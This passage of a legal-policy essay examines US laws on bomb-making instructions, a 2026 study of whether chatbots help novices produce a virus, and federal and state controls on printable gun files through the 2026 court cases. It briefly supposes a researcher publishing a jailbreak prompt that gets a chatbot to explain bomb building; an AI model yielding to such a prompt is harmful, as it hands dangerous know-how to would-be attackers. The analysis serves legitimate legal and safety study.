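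The result, enacted in 1999, was section 842(p) of Title 18 of the US Code. It covers anyone who teaches, demonstrates or distributes information on how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, a term that includes biological and chemical weapons. There are two routes to a conviction:

- **Intent.** The defendant wants someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence. Prosecutors need not identify a particular reader.
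- **Knowledge.** The defendant knows that a particular recipient plans to use the information for such a crime. Prosecutors need not show that the defendant wanted the crime to happen.

Unlike aiding and abetting, neither route requires that anyone actually commit the violent crime.

Prosecutors have seldom used the law. Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website in California, pleaded guilty under the intent route after putting bomb-making information online, and in 2003 a judge sentenced him to a year in prison. The first important test of the knowledge route came more than 20 years later, in the case of Christopher Arthur, who sold manuals and videos on resisting a tyrannical government. In 2020 the FBI searched a customer's home and found 14 live pipe bombs identical to those in Arthur's manuals. But prosecutors based the section 842(p) charge on a private lesson. An informant had told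 Arthur that federal agents had visited the informant's house and would probably return, and had then paid him for three hours of training that covered explosive traps. A jury convicted Arthur of this and of several weapons offences, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, including 20 for the teaching.

Prosecutors relied on the lesson, even though it was the manuals that had reached a man with bombs. To convict Arthur for selling the manuals, they would have had to prove either that he wanted his customers to commit violent crimes or that he knew of a particular customer's plan. One of the manuals said that he did not advocate hurting the innocent. The informant's recording was much better evidence of what Arthur knew.

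In December 2025 the Fourth Circuit upheld the law by two votes to one. Judge Agee (2025), in *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur*, compared the lesson to handing explosives to someone who has said he plans to kill federal agents. That would not be free speech, and Agee saw no real difference when the seller supplies knowledge instead. Under his narrow reading of the knowledge route, a man who sends a book on bomb-making to ten people commits no crime if one of them later says he plans to use it, because the sender did not know of the plan when he sent the book.

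Judge Roger Gregory, dissenting, objected that the law punishes speakers for what their listeners intend. Speakers know their own purpose but have to guess at their listeners', and juries may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Gregory imagined a professor who lectures on combustion after receiving a threatening letter from someone who might attend. Agee replied that such examples were far-fetched and that the law had led to hardly any prosecutions of this kind in 26 years.

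The judges also disagreed about whether the information made a difference. Agee wrote that without Arthur's lesson the informant could not have carried out the crime he described. Gregory cited the Justice Department's finding that such instructions were available almost everywhere. Arthur had told the informant that he kept some of his material off the internet, so the lesson may have added to what was publicly available. But the court had no evidence that a determined buyer could not have found an equivalent elsewhere.

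Five weeks after that decision, a different panel of the Fourth Circuit wrote in Al-Timimi's case that aiding and abetting requires an intent to bring about a particular crime. The two rulings are compatible because section 842(p) creates a separate offence. But Agee had defended liability based on knowledge largely by comparing it to aiding and abetting, so the second opinion seems to weaken his argument. The Supreme Court has not decided whether knowledge is enough.

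### Information with lawful uses

Volokh (2004), in *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, argued that disputes over bomb manuals, security flaws, copyright and many other subjects raise the same question of what to do about speech that gives criminals useful information. He noted that the Supreme Court had never directly addressed it. The problem is that the same information usually has lawful uses too. Miners, demolition crews and novelists have reasons to read about explosives, and a publisher cannot sell them a book while keeping it from bombers. Matwyshyn (2013), in *Hacking Speech*, examined the same problem with descriptions of software flaws, which help engineers repair a system and intruders break into it.

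A reader of the blog Schneier on Security (2005) quoted Volokh's proposed rule, which would protect such speech with three exceptions. The government could punish a person who gives information to a few people he knows are likely to use it for crime. It could also restrict material that has almost no lawful value, and information that could cause extraordinary harm, "on the order of a nuclear attack or a plague", even if it also has lawful uses.

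Volokh's rule does not depend on whether the speaker wanted to help criminals. He was sceptical of tests based on purpose because two people may publish the same page with the same knowledge of who might read it, and jurors, who can only guess at their reasons, may convict the one whose politics they dislike. Judge Gregory came close to the opposite conclusion. He was troubled by the knowledge route and thought that requiring intent would reduce the danger to free speech. Under Volokh's rule, the knowledge route is easier to defend because it concerns information given to particular people, while the intent route also covers publication to the whole world, which Volokh would usually protect.

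His rule handles some prompts well. A prompt whose only use is to make sexual images of a real child has no lawful value. The first exception covers a man who sends a friend a prompt for malicious software, knowing the friend plans to rob a bank's customers. The hardest cases are prompts that produce ordinary information about biology or chemistry. A student and a would-be poisoner might type the same question, so a government that wanted to restrict such prompts would have to rely on the exception for catastrophic harm. That exception makes sense only if the information could lead to a catastrophe.

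### Are instructions what is missing?

Many people have failed to make a weapon even with instructions. They may lack materials, equipment, money or practice. If these are the real obstacles, banning instructions will burden lawful readers without preventing much harm.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this question in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, and the other could also use the leading chatbots of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers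 chose a type of virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. Staff gave safety training and stated the goals, but did not explain the methods or say which materials to use.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

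Participants described some of the reasons. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners would have had trouble noticing. Those who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

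Both groups could look up methods online, so the trial compared two sources of instructions and had no group without any. All 153 beginners had plenty of written information, a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks, but only nine completed the core tasks.

Some of the trial's limits suggest that it understates the risk. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Its participants were novices, and a trained biologist might get much more out of a chatbot. Most importantly, it tested models from summer 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. Other limits suggest that the trial overstates the risk. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, perhaps from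 a company that checks its DNA orders. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them.

Developers have since become more worried. Anthropic (September 2026), in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, treated that model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for weapons that already exist. In November the company judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. These judgements concern when a model needs stronger safeguards, not how many novices would succeed in a laboratory. Nobody has published a trial of the same size with the 2026 models, so the best experimental evidence is more than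 a year out of date, which is a long time in this field.

The result for viruses also doesn't extend to images or software, where a recipe matters more because a machine can follow it. In the laboratory, people had to carry out the recipe by hand, and most failed. An image model carries out the prompt itself, so the user needs almost no skill.

### What intent would mean for sharing a prompt

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb, and publishes it to show that the chatbot's safeguards are weak. She is not guilty under the intent route of section 842(p), because she does not want to help a bomber. A man who copies her prompt into a chat group for people planning attacks, and urges them to use it, could be guilty under that route. If a reader tells the researcher that he wants to bomb an office and she then sends him the prompt, she may be guilty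 under the knowledge route. If he tells her only after she has published it, she is protected under Agee's reading, even if she leaves it online.

This approach protects research and public debate, but proving intent would often be difficult. *Hit Man* ran to 130 pages and was full of encouragement to kill, which gave a jury plenty of evidence about its purpose. A prompt may be only two neutral sentences, so prosecutors would have to rely on the name of the group where someone posted it, the messages around it or what the person said in private. They would have very little evidence against someone who reposted it anonymously and without comment.

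Platforms could not use software that recognises the prompt to separate lawful copies from unlawful ones, because the researcher and the man in the chat group posted identical text. Section 842(p) does not apply to prompts for sexual images or most malicious software. For those, prosecutors would usually need another law or a charge of aiding and abetting. Aiding and abetting could be hard to prove if the person who used the prompt ran the model at home.

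A ban on possession would avoid the need to prove intent, and Britain already bans possession of manuals on making abuse images. But a similar ban on the bomb prompt would also criminalise the researcher unless the law gave her a defence.

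## Federal controls on printable gun files, 2013 to 2021

A machine does much of the work of making a gun from a printable file, whereas the reader of a bomb manual has to do all the work. The file is therefore more like DVD-copying code than like *Hit Man*. The user still has to choose settings, find other parts and assemble the gun. When the US government tried to keep such files off the internet, it and its opponents disagreed about how much that remaining work mattered.

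### From design file to printed part

Designers use computer-aided design (CAD) software to make a design file, which describes the shape of a part. Most 3D printers cannot use this file directly, so the user opens it in a program called a slicer, which divides the shape into thin layers and works out a path for the print head through each one. The slicer writes those paths as a list of commands, usually in G-code. The printer follows the commands, laying down melted plastic one layer at a time. A computer-controlled mill also follows a list of commands, but it cuts the part out of a solid block, often of metal.

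Few people print a whole gun. American law treats one part of most guns as the firearm, usually the frame of a handgun or the receiver of a rifle, which holds the working mechanism. Judge Eugene Davis explained in the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016) that this part ordinarily carries the serial number and buying one may require a background check, while people can usually buy the other parts anonymously. Someone who prints a frame can therefore add metal parts from a shop to make a gun the police cannot trace.

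The complaint in *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, which the California Attorney General filed in February 2026 against a group that shares gun files, gives some idea of the effort needed to make a printed gun. State investigators downloaded a pistol design and printed three frames, which took about seven and a half hours each. An agent then assembled a working pistol from one frame and bought parts in an hour. The designers had supplied print settings, a shopping list and step-by-step instructions, so the investigators had few decisions to make. The complaint alleges that even novices find assembly easy, but this agent was a supervisor in the state's firearms bureau.

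### The Liberator

Cody Wilson founded Defense Distributed, a Texas nonprofit, in 2012. According to von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?*, Wilson wanted to make the state's power to regulate guns technologically irrelevant. In May 2013 the group released files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic, with a metal firing pin. On 8 May the State Department told the group to take down those files and others for several gun parts. By then people had downloaded the Liberator files "hundreds of thousands of times", according to a judge who later heard the case.

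The department used the same Munitions List it had applied to Karn's disk and Bernstein's encryption program. The list covered "technical data" about weapons, including blueprints and instructions, and showing such data to a foreigner counted as an export under the rules. Because foreigners can visit a public website, the department's view was that anyone who posted a gun file was exporting it and needed a licence, although the rules did not stop Americans from printing the pistol for themselves.

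Defense Distributed removed the files and asked the department which of them it controlled. The rules called for an answer within 45 days, but the department took nearly two years. It cleared a few files and said the rest needed a licence.

The State Department's demand did little to limit access to the files. Defense Distributed posted nothing new while it waited, but copies of the Liberator files stayed on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. By late 2015, designers elsewhere had published plans for largely plastic handguns that could fire six or eight shots.

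### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

In 2015 Defense Distributed sued, arguing that the licensing rule was a prior restraint. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let it post files until the court decided the case. The trial judge refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the refusal two to one.

Davis reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would deprive Defense Distributed of its rights for a time, while wrongly granting it would leave the new files online "essentially forever", even if the government later won. Defense Distributed objected that its old files were already widely available. Davis answered that the group also planned to release new ones, including files for milling the receiver of an AR-15 rifle.

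The argument that nobody can reliably withdraw a published file is a good one for files that nobody has published yet, but it would apply to almost anything on the internet. A government that claimed a serious security interest could therefore win at this early stage every time, however weak its legal case. The supposedly temporary loss had lasted more than three years by then. The majority took no position on whether the files were speech.

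Judge Edith Jones dissented. She thought that exporting meant shipping goods abroad, not publishing something on an American website. In her view, the licensing rule singled out files for their subject, so it faced strict scrutiny, and it failed because it covered far too much. A hobby gunsmith might need a licence to discuss a new design on a blog. The government's lawyer gave no definite answer when the judges asked whether the rule covered posting technical data that had appeared in library books or *Popular Mechanics*. Yet the department allowed people to share the same data at conferences and in libraries, where foreigners could also see it.

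Jones also found that the government had contradicted itself. In Bernstein's case, the official in charge of these controls had told the court that they did not require approval before the general publication of scientific information. Jones could find no earlier case in nearly 40 years in which the department had used the controls against files posted online.

The government's main answer was that the files were functional, because a person could download one and make a gun "at the push of a button". Jones replied that a CAD file does not direct a computer to do anything. Somebody has to supply the slicer, printer and plastic, then finish and assemble the parts. She concluded that a CAD file differs from a blueprint only in degree, and distinguished it from DeCSS, a program that could decrypt a DVD by itself.

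Her description fits a design file better than a milling file. In its brief, Defense Distributed called both kinds a "recipe" and described milling files as text that sets out coordinates and functions "to direct a drill". Milling files were among those the company most wanted to release. It also sold a desktop mill that could run them, and the department let it export the mill and the manual without restriction, even though the government controlled the files.

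The full Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case in 2017, by nine votes to five.

### The settlement and the Seattle injunctions

In 2018 the State Department settled with Defense Distributed, agreeing to let it release its files and to take them off the Munitions List. The settlement was surprising because the government had won every ruling so far. von Sohsten reports that a State Department spokesman later said the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably lose on First Amendment grounds. But the Trump administration had also proposed that May to move most ordinary firearms from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's more flexible export rules, and the files may have been part of that plan anyway.

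A group of states sued in Seattle to stop the release of the files. Judge Robert Lasnik blocked it on 31 July 2018. In November 2019 he set aside the State Department's decision because the department had not properly explained its change of position or given Congress the required notice. He ruled on procedural grounds, so he did not decide the First Amendment question.

The administration tried again in January 2020 with two formal rules that would transfer export control of most non-automatic guns, and the files for making them, from the State Department to Commerce. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued. On 6 March, three days before the rules took effect, another Seattle judge, Richard Jones, issued an injunction that blocked the transfer only for the printing files, as Lawfare describes. The files therefore stayed under State Department control for more than a year after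 Commerce took over exports of ordinary pistols.

In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), decided on 27 April, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ended the injunction. According to Courthouse News, Judges Jay Bybee and Ryan Nelson held that courts had no authority to review the change. Senator Markey's office, which wanted the Biden administration to reverse the change, noted that the court had not considered whether it was good policy. The Los Angeles Times headline *U.S. court says ‘ghost gun’ plans can be posted online* (2021) was misleading, because after the ruling took effect on 26 May, people still needed approval to post the files, now from the Commerce Department instead of the State Department.

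### The machine-ready rule

Commerce does not usually control information that anyone has published, including on the internet. Under the original 2018 proposal, the transfer would therefore have freed gun files completely. Many of the nearly 3,000 public comments objected to the transfer, and a large number of private citizens wrote about 3D printing. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), Commerce's export-control office responded by adding an exception, section 734.7(c) of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A file falls under it if it meets three conditions:

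- It is for producing a complete firearm, a frame or a receiver of a kind that Commerce controls.
- Somebody makes it available by posting it on the internet.
- It is a digital file, for example in the AMF or G-code format, that is "ready for insertion" into a printer, a mill or a similar machine.

Anyone who wants to post such a file needs a licence, but the rule is close to a ban. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021), the bureau reviews applications under a "policy of denial" because posting a file sends it to every country at once, including embargoed ones. Violators face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Each person who reposts a file needs a separate licence, even if copies are already online.

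The rule leaves a good deal alone:

| What somebody does | Does section 734.7(c) apply? |
|---|---|
| Posts G-code for a pistol frame on a public website | Yes |
| Posts a CAD file that a slicer can convert almost unaided | Yes, according to the 2021 guidance |
| Publishes a book of drawings and written instructions | No |
| Posts a file for a barrel alone | No, because a barrel is not a frame or receiver |
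| Mails a machine-ready file to another American within the country | No |
| Emails the same file to a German living in Texas | No, but other export rules require a licence |

A website can also avoid this rule by admitting only Americans and Canadians, but it has to check who they are, and asking them to tick a box is not enough.

The rule is hardest to apply when a file still needs some work before a machine can use it. When the Bureau introduced the rule, it described files that a machine operator could load "without further modification". On that reading, a publisher could avoid the rule by posting a design file and leaving the slicing to whoever downloaded it, which might take a few minutes with free software. But the regulation gives AMF as an example of a covered format, and an AMF file describes a shape and normally needs slicing too.

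The 2021 guidance addresses this gap by extending the rule to any CAD file that software can turn into machine commands with "no or minimal additional information or manipulation". A pistol design that comes with recommended print settings would probably count, since the user only has to copy them. But the guidance does not define "minimal", and it includes a warning that it should not be treated as legal advice. A defendant could argue that a file that still needs slicing is not "ready" in the ordinary sense. As slicers improve, more design files will need only minimal work, so the rule may come to cover files that were lawful to post when their designers made them.

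A publisher might also post half a file now and the rest later. The Bureau says its general ban on evading export rules would cover this, but officials would have to prove that the publisher meant to evade them.

Regulators had reasons to accept a line this unstable. The State Department's broader control covered blueprints and written instructions, which are much easier to defend as speech. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that machine-ready files are functional because they can cause a machine to make a gun, so restricting them does not violate the First Amendment. It left books alone because the harm it feared came from easy, untraceable distribution over the internet. The government drew much the same distinction between Karn's book and his disk. Most of Jones's examples, such as the gunsmith's blog, don't apply to this distinction, but her argument about CAD files still applies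 to the 2021 guidance. Everytown, which campaigns for gun control, complained in *Urgent State Department Action to Prevent Publication of 3D Printed Firearms Files* that shortcomings in Commerce's rule made online publication a much greater threat. No court has ruled on whether Commerce's rule is constitutional.

The same distinction would be of little use for AI prompts. A gun design can exist as a drawing that people read or as a file that a machine runs, and turning the drawing into the file takes some work. A prompt is the same text for people and machines, so a rule against machine-ready prompts would also cover a prompt printed in a research paper.

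### The rule since 2021

The machine-ready rule was still in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulations, under *§ 734.7 Published* in August 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2024) reorganised the controls on firearms, and the machine-ready rule now names four categories of controlled items instead of one. When the bureau rescinded the 2024 changes in September 2025, it did not amend this part of the regulations.

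Commerce does not appear to have publicly penalised anyone for posting a gun file in breach of the rule, although there have been many possible targets. The California Attorney General alleges that in January 2026 an analyst downloaded more than 240 files from the defendants' public pages by clicking a button, including over 150 designs for guns and banned accessories. One pistol design came with a list of print settings and a note that its files were already oriented and scaled correctly. If these allegations are accurate, at least some of the files seem to fit the description in the 2021 guidance.

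The threat of 20 years in prison may still deter companies and cautious hobbyists, though nobody can count the files that people decided not to post. The rule has not kept a large public collection offline. California brought its case under state law, which applies whether or not a foreigner can download the files.

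## State bans on printable gun files and the 2026 appeals ruling

The federal rule on printable gun files is an export control, so it doesn't stop Americans from mailing the files to each other. States that wanted to stop residents from printing untraceable guns had to write their own laws, as New Jersey did in 2018. When Defense Distributed challenged New Jersey's law, a federal appeals court set out a five-factor test for when computer code counts as speech.

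### New Jersey's crime

In July 2018, with the State Department about to let Defense Distributed publish its files, New Jersey's attorney general told the company to stop offering them to people in the state. He threatened to sue it for negligence and for creating a public nuisance. The company took the files down, then spent the autumn mailing them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In November the legislature made it a crime to supply such files by any route. Prosecutors have to prove four things:

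- The defendant distributed something. The definition includes selling, displaying, advertising and offering, and even agreeing or trying to distribute.
- The recipient was in New Jersey and was not registered or licensed there as a gun manufacturer.
- The thing was a CAD file, or other code or instructions "stored and displayed in electronic format as a digital model".
- It "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, a receiver, a magazine or another firearm component.

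This is a second-degree crime, which in New Jersey normally means five to ten years in prison. The same statute makes it a crime to print a gun or gun part without a manufacturer's licence, but it does not ban possessing the file.

New Jersey's law is broader than the federal rule. It applies to a file for a barrel and explicitly names CAD files. Prosecutors also do not have to show that the sender wanted or expected anyone to commit a crime with the gun, whereas the federal law on bomb-making instructions requires similar proof. Neither New Jersey's law nor the federal rule covers printed books or drawings.

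Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020 and now screens visitors, refusing to send files abroad or to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. The law has therefore at least changed what this company does. According to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), changing the company's behaviour was the law's main aim. At the signing ceremony, the attorney general named the company's founder, Cody Wilson, and warned, "we will come after you." A judge might take those remarks as evidence that the state was singling out a speaker, though the state could answer that it was pursuing the best-known supplier.

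### The Third Circuit's ruling

Defense Distributed sued together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files. In 2021 a judge in Texas sent the claims against New Jersey to a federal court in that state. The Fifth Circuit held that the transfer was a mistake and had the Texas judge ask for the case back, but the New Jersey court refused. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from New Jersey, let the New Jersey court keep the case and upheld its dismissal.

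The plaintiffs had argued that the law was too vague because a file that "may be used" by one programmer can be useless to another. Judge Cheryl Krause, who wrote the opinion, replied that the test is what the file can do, not how skilled its owner is. If the file's capability is in doubt, she reasoned, prosecutors will fail to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. Her answer works well for a pistol frame but is less reassuring for small components, since a file for an ordinary spring or pin might also produce a gun part, and Krause wrote that a file's other uses make no difference.

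The plaintiffs' main argument was that all computer code is speech. Krause agreed with earlier courts in the encryption and DVD cases that the First Amendment can cover code. But she held that a court cannot assume it does, because code is "inherently functional". Anyone claiming protection has to show that the law restricts a use of the code that communicates ideas. She pointed out that laws against spreading ransomware are not unconstitutional just because ransomware is code. But Eric Corley's defeat in the DVD case suggests that a government could ban ransomware even if a court treated it as speech.

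The plaintiffs also argued that their files were speech because they contained information. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions, the Supreme Court wrote that creating and spreading information is speech. Krause treated this as a passing remark. In her view, the Court had struck down the law in that case because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. A later court could reasonably give the remark more weight, since the justices also saw a strong argument that the data themselves were speech.

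Krause thought the dispute had more in common with cases about navigation charts. In a 1991 case about a mushroom encyclopedia, the Ninth Circuit had called the book "pure thought and expression" but compared an aeronautical chart to a compass. A pilot relies on a chart without considering whether to agree with it, and someone printing a gun uses a file in much the same way. The comparison is weaker as legal authority, because those cases were about compensation. Two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms sued the book's publisher, and the chart cases arose from crashes that the victims' side blamed on faulty charts. A court can make a chart-maker pay for an error without accepting that the government could ban an accurate chart.

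Krause concluded that courts should decide whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code by looking at five factors:

- its technical nature, for example whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- its purpose, which may be to perform a function, to express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

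She did not rank the factors or say how many a publisher has to satisfy. The factors could easily conflict for a pistol frame design, since people can study it on a screen as well as print it.

Krause did not apply the test to any gun file because the complaint contained too little information. It listed file formats and referred to files "concerning" the Liberator pistol or the AR-15 rifle, which could mean a printable part or a history of the weapon. Some files were plain text about federal gun laws, which New Jersey's statute does not restrict. The plaintiffs had therefore failed to show which of their files the law banned, or that the banned files were speech. They had said that the files were "mere information stores" that did nothing by themselves, and that every one had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but they had not explained what any particular file expressed.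 The trial judge had told them what to add and given them a chance to add it, but they declined, perhaps because they wanted a ruling that would cover all code.

The Third Circuit did not decide whether printable gun files are speech, whether New Jersey's law is content-based or a prior restraint, or whether the law would survive First Amendment scrutiny. The law remains in force because this challenge failed, but no appeals court has found it constitutional.

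Both sides have described the ruling in ways that suit them. The title of the New York Law Journal's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), an article from Everytown, which had supported New Jersey in court, claims far more than Krause decided. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the loss to "legal technicalities", which is closer to the truth, though the plaintiffs could have fixed the problem themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the ruling as good for technology companies because it confirms that code can be speech if judges find it expressive enough.

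### The petition to the Supreme Court

In April the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, and in August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take it. Defense Distributed argues that Krause considered the code's function too early. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit treated source code as speech and left its function for the later stage, when a court weighs the government's reasons. Under Krause's approach, a publisher can lose before the government has given any reasons.

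The company points out that the Supreme Court doesn't treat other harmful speech this way. The Court treats threats and incitement as speech, then asks when the state may punish them. It has also refused to exclude new media such as films, the internet and video games. The company adds that Krause's test is hard to satisfy at the start of a lawsuit, because a plaintiff with an unfamiliar technology may need an expert to explain its users, purpose and message before either side has gathered evidence.

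The argument about timing is a good one because it affects what New Jersey has to prove. Under *Junger*, the state would have to show that printed guns are a real problem and that its ban directly reduces that problem, neither of which it has had to show.

But this case is a poor one for settling the question. *Junger* concerned source code that programmers write and read, while a CAD file mostly describes a shape. Even if the Supreme Court adopted the *Junger* rule, the complaint would still not identify which files New Jersey bans, which Krause treated as a separate defect. The company says the case is ideal because no facts are in dispute, but none are in dispute largely because the company declined to supply them.

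The petition also asks whether the New Jersey court should have returned the case to Texas. The justices could take the case to decide only that question, without deciding the one about code.

New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The Court asked for a response on 24 September, as it normally does before agreeing to hear a case, and the state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. As of 2 December, the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), number 26-184, listed nothing further. If the justices decline to hear the case, federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware will have to use the five factors, while those in Ohio and the rest of the Sixth Circuit follow *Junger*.

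### California and the Gatalog

California has a similar ban. Since 2023 officials have been able to bring civil lawsuits against anyone who knowingly distributes "digital firearm manufacturing code" to a person in the state. There are exceptions for licensed manufacturers, police, forensic laboratories and soldiers on duty. The definition, as CTRLPew's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) sets it out, is worded almost the same as New Jersey's and covers design files, manufacturing files and other code or instructions in the form of a digital model. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. The state does not have to prove a civil case beyond reasonable doubt, so a defendant in California could not rely on that safeguard, which Krause offered in answer to the complaint about vagueness.

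Two additions took effect on 1 January 2026. One lets a court presume, unless the defendant proves otherwise, that whoever owns or manages a website is responsible for code on it. The other bans knowingly, wilfully or recklessly promoting or facilitating the unlawful manufacture of guns. It doesn't mention code, so it could apply to a written guide, which is much more clearly speech than a design file is. Recklessness is also easier to prove than the intent or knowledge that federal prosecutors must show in a case about bomb-making instructions. If other courts require proof that a publisher wanted to help criminals, as Judge Luttig suggested in the *Hit Man* case, the second addition will be harder to defend than the ban on code. New York's 2026 law also regulates the printers.

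In February 2026 California and the city of San Francisco sued a group of designers in Florida, the Gatalog Foundation, under the state's law. They also sued a related company called CTRLPew and three men who help run both organizations. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the group offers more than 150 designs free on Odysee, a video and file-sharing site. More than 130 are for guns, and the rest are for accessories that California bans, such as silencers and small devices that make a pistol fire automatically.

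The state concludes from its investigators' test build that someone can make a working pistol in 8.5 hours. That figure excludes the time needed to order and receive the other parts. The state also compares the price of a printer (about $200) and a spool of plastic ($20 to $30) with that of a factory-made pistol ($500 or more). But the buyer must also pay for the parts that aren't printed. Two of the defendants run a company that sells kits of these parts.

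CTRLPew and one of its principals, Alexander Holladay, sued California in a federal court in Florida on 11 February, as Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) reported. The Third Circuit ruled the next day. Florida is outside that circuit, but on 27 February the judge called Krause's reasoning "persuasive" and adopted the five factors. The judge then refused temporary protection because this complaint, too, contained too little detail about the files.

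In May, CTRLPew filed a much more detailed complaint that covers every factor. California's allegations, and a few of CTRLPew's own, suggest how a court might rule on it.

| Factor | CTRLPew's case | What points the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | The models describe shapes and contain no commands for a printer | Free slicing software produces the commands |
| Use | Most people view, rotate and compare the models on a screen | One plaintiff made his gun with material from the site |
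| Who communicates with whom | Designers address readers, engineers and collectors | A user can pass the model to a slicer and then to a printer |
| Purpose | Art, humour and political comment | The group says it wants strangers to be able to build its designs successfully |
| Message | One pistol frame mocks a governor's views on gun control | A plain frame may convey little beyond its own shape |

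CTRLPew calls its models "digital sculptures" and compares them to ordinary image files. Its best example is a pistol frame with a cartoon of Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, and the words "Cereal Number 1", a joke about serial numbers. This frame is plainly political satire, but a designer could put a joke on every frame, and each would still print as a gun part. A court could accept that the cartoon is speech and still uphold the ban because of what the rest of the file can do, much as the Second Circuit did with the DVD-copying program.

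CTRLPew's own evidence also shows how useful the files are. Jonathan Adams, one of the plaintiffs, keeps a printed gun for home defence, and its grip has broken off three times. He wants a stronger version that Holladay has designed but not published. This practical need supports his claim that the ban affects lawful owners, but it does not support the comparison with sculpture.

The case also raises the question of how far one state can control a website run from another. Holladay says he can't tell whether an anonymous visitor is in California, especially if the visitor hides their location. Defense Distributed's screening suggests that a publisher can at least try to find out. California has said that if it wins an injunction, it may have to enforce the order through internet providers and social media platforms. That could also make the files harder to find for people in Florida, where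 printing such a gun may be lawful.

Holladay says he has stopped publishing new gun designs because of California's lawsuit. The claim helps him argue that California is suppressing his speech, but it may well be true, since he faces penalties of $25,000 per violation. If so, the lawsuit has slowed the release of new designs, though it can't remove the copies people downloaded before it began.

### Laws against having the file

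Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom have laws that can be used against a person who has a printable gun file, so authorities do not need to reach a publisher in another country.

In 2015, the Australian state of New South Wales added section 51F to its Firearms Act 1996. Under that section, anyone who possesses a digital blueprint for making a gun on a 3D printer or an electronic milling machine, without authority to make guns, can go to prison for up to 14 years. Prosecutors do not have to show that the person planned to print the gun. Singapore's Guns, Explosives and Weapons Control Act 2021 also bans unauthorised possession of digital blueprints for guns.

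British prosecutors have used section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 against people who kept manuals for printed guns. Under that section, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist is a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. In 2025 the government proposed a more specific offence in its Crime and Policing Bill. It would cover templates for printed gun parts, but only where the circumstances suggest that someone will use them in a serious crime.

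Possession laws are most useful when the police already have a suspect's computer, because they can charge him before he has made a gun, without proving where he got the file or whether he sent it to anyone. The laws do little about people who have not come to police attention. They can also apply to collectors, journalists and people who were merely curious. The British proposal reduces this risk by taking the circumstances into account, while New South Wales relies more on defences and on prosecutors' judgement. An American state that copied either law would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

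### Printed guns in police figures

American police are recovering far more ghost guns, which are privately made guns without serial numbers. Recoveries of suspected ghost guns rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023, according to federal figures cited by the Attorney General of California. In California, police reported 26 in 2015, but an average of more than 11,000 a year from 2021 to 2025.

These figures do not show how many of the guns were printed. Most ghost guns were once made from unfinished frames or receivers, often sold in kits, which buyers completed with a drill and hand tools. San Francisco police recovered hundreds of ghost guns in connection with crimes between 2022 and 2025, and about 40 guns with printed parts. If "hundreds" means at least 200, printed guns were at most about a fifth of the total. San Francisco is only one city, but its figures suggest that kits contributed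 more to the national increase than printable files did.

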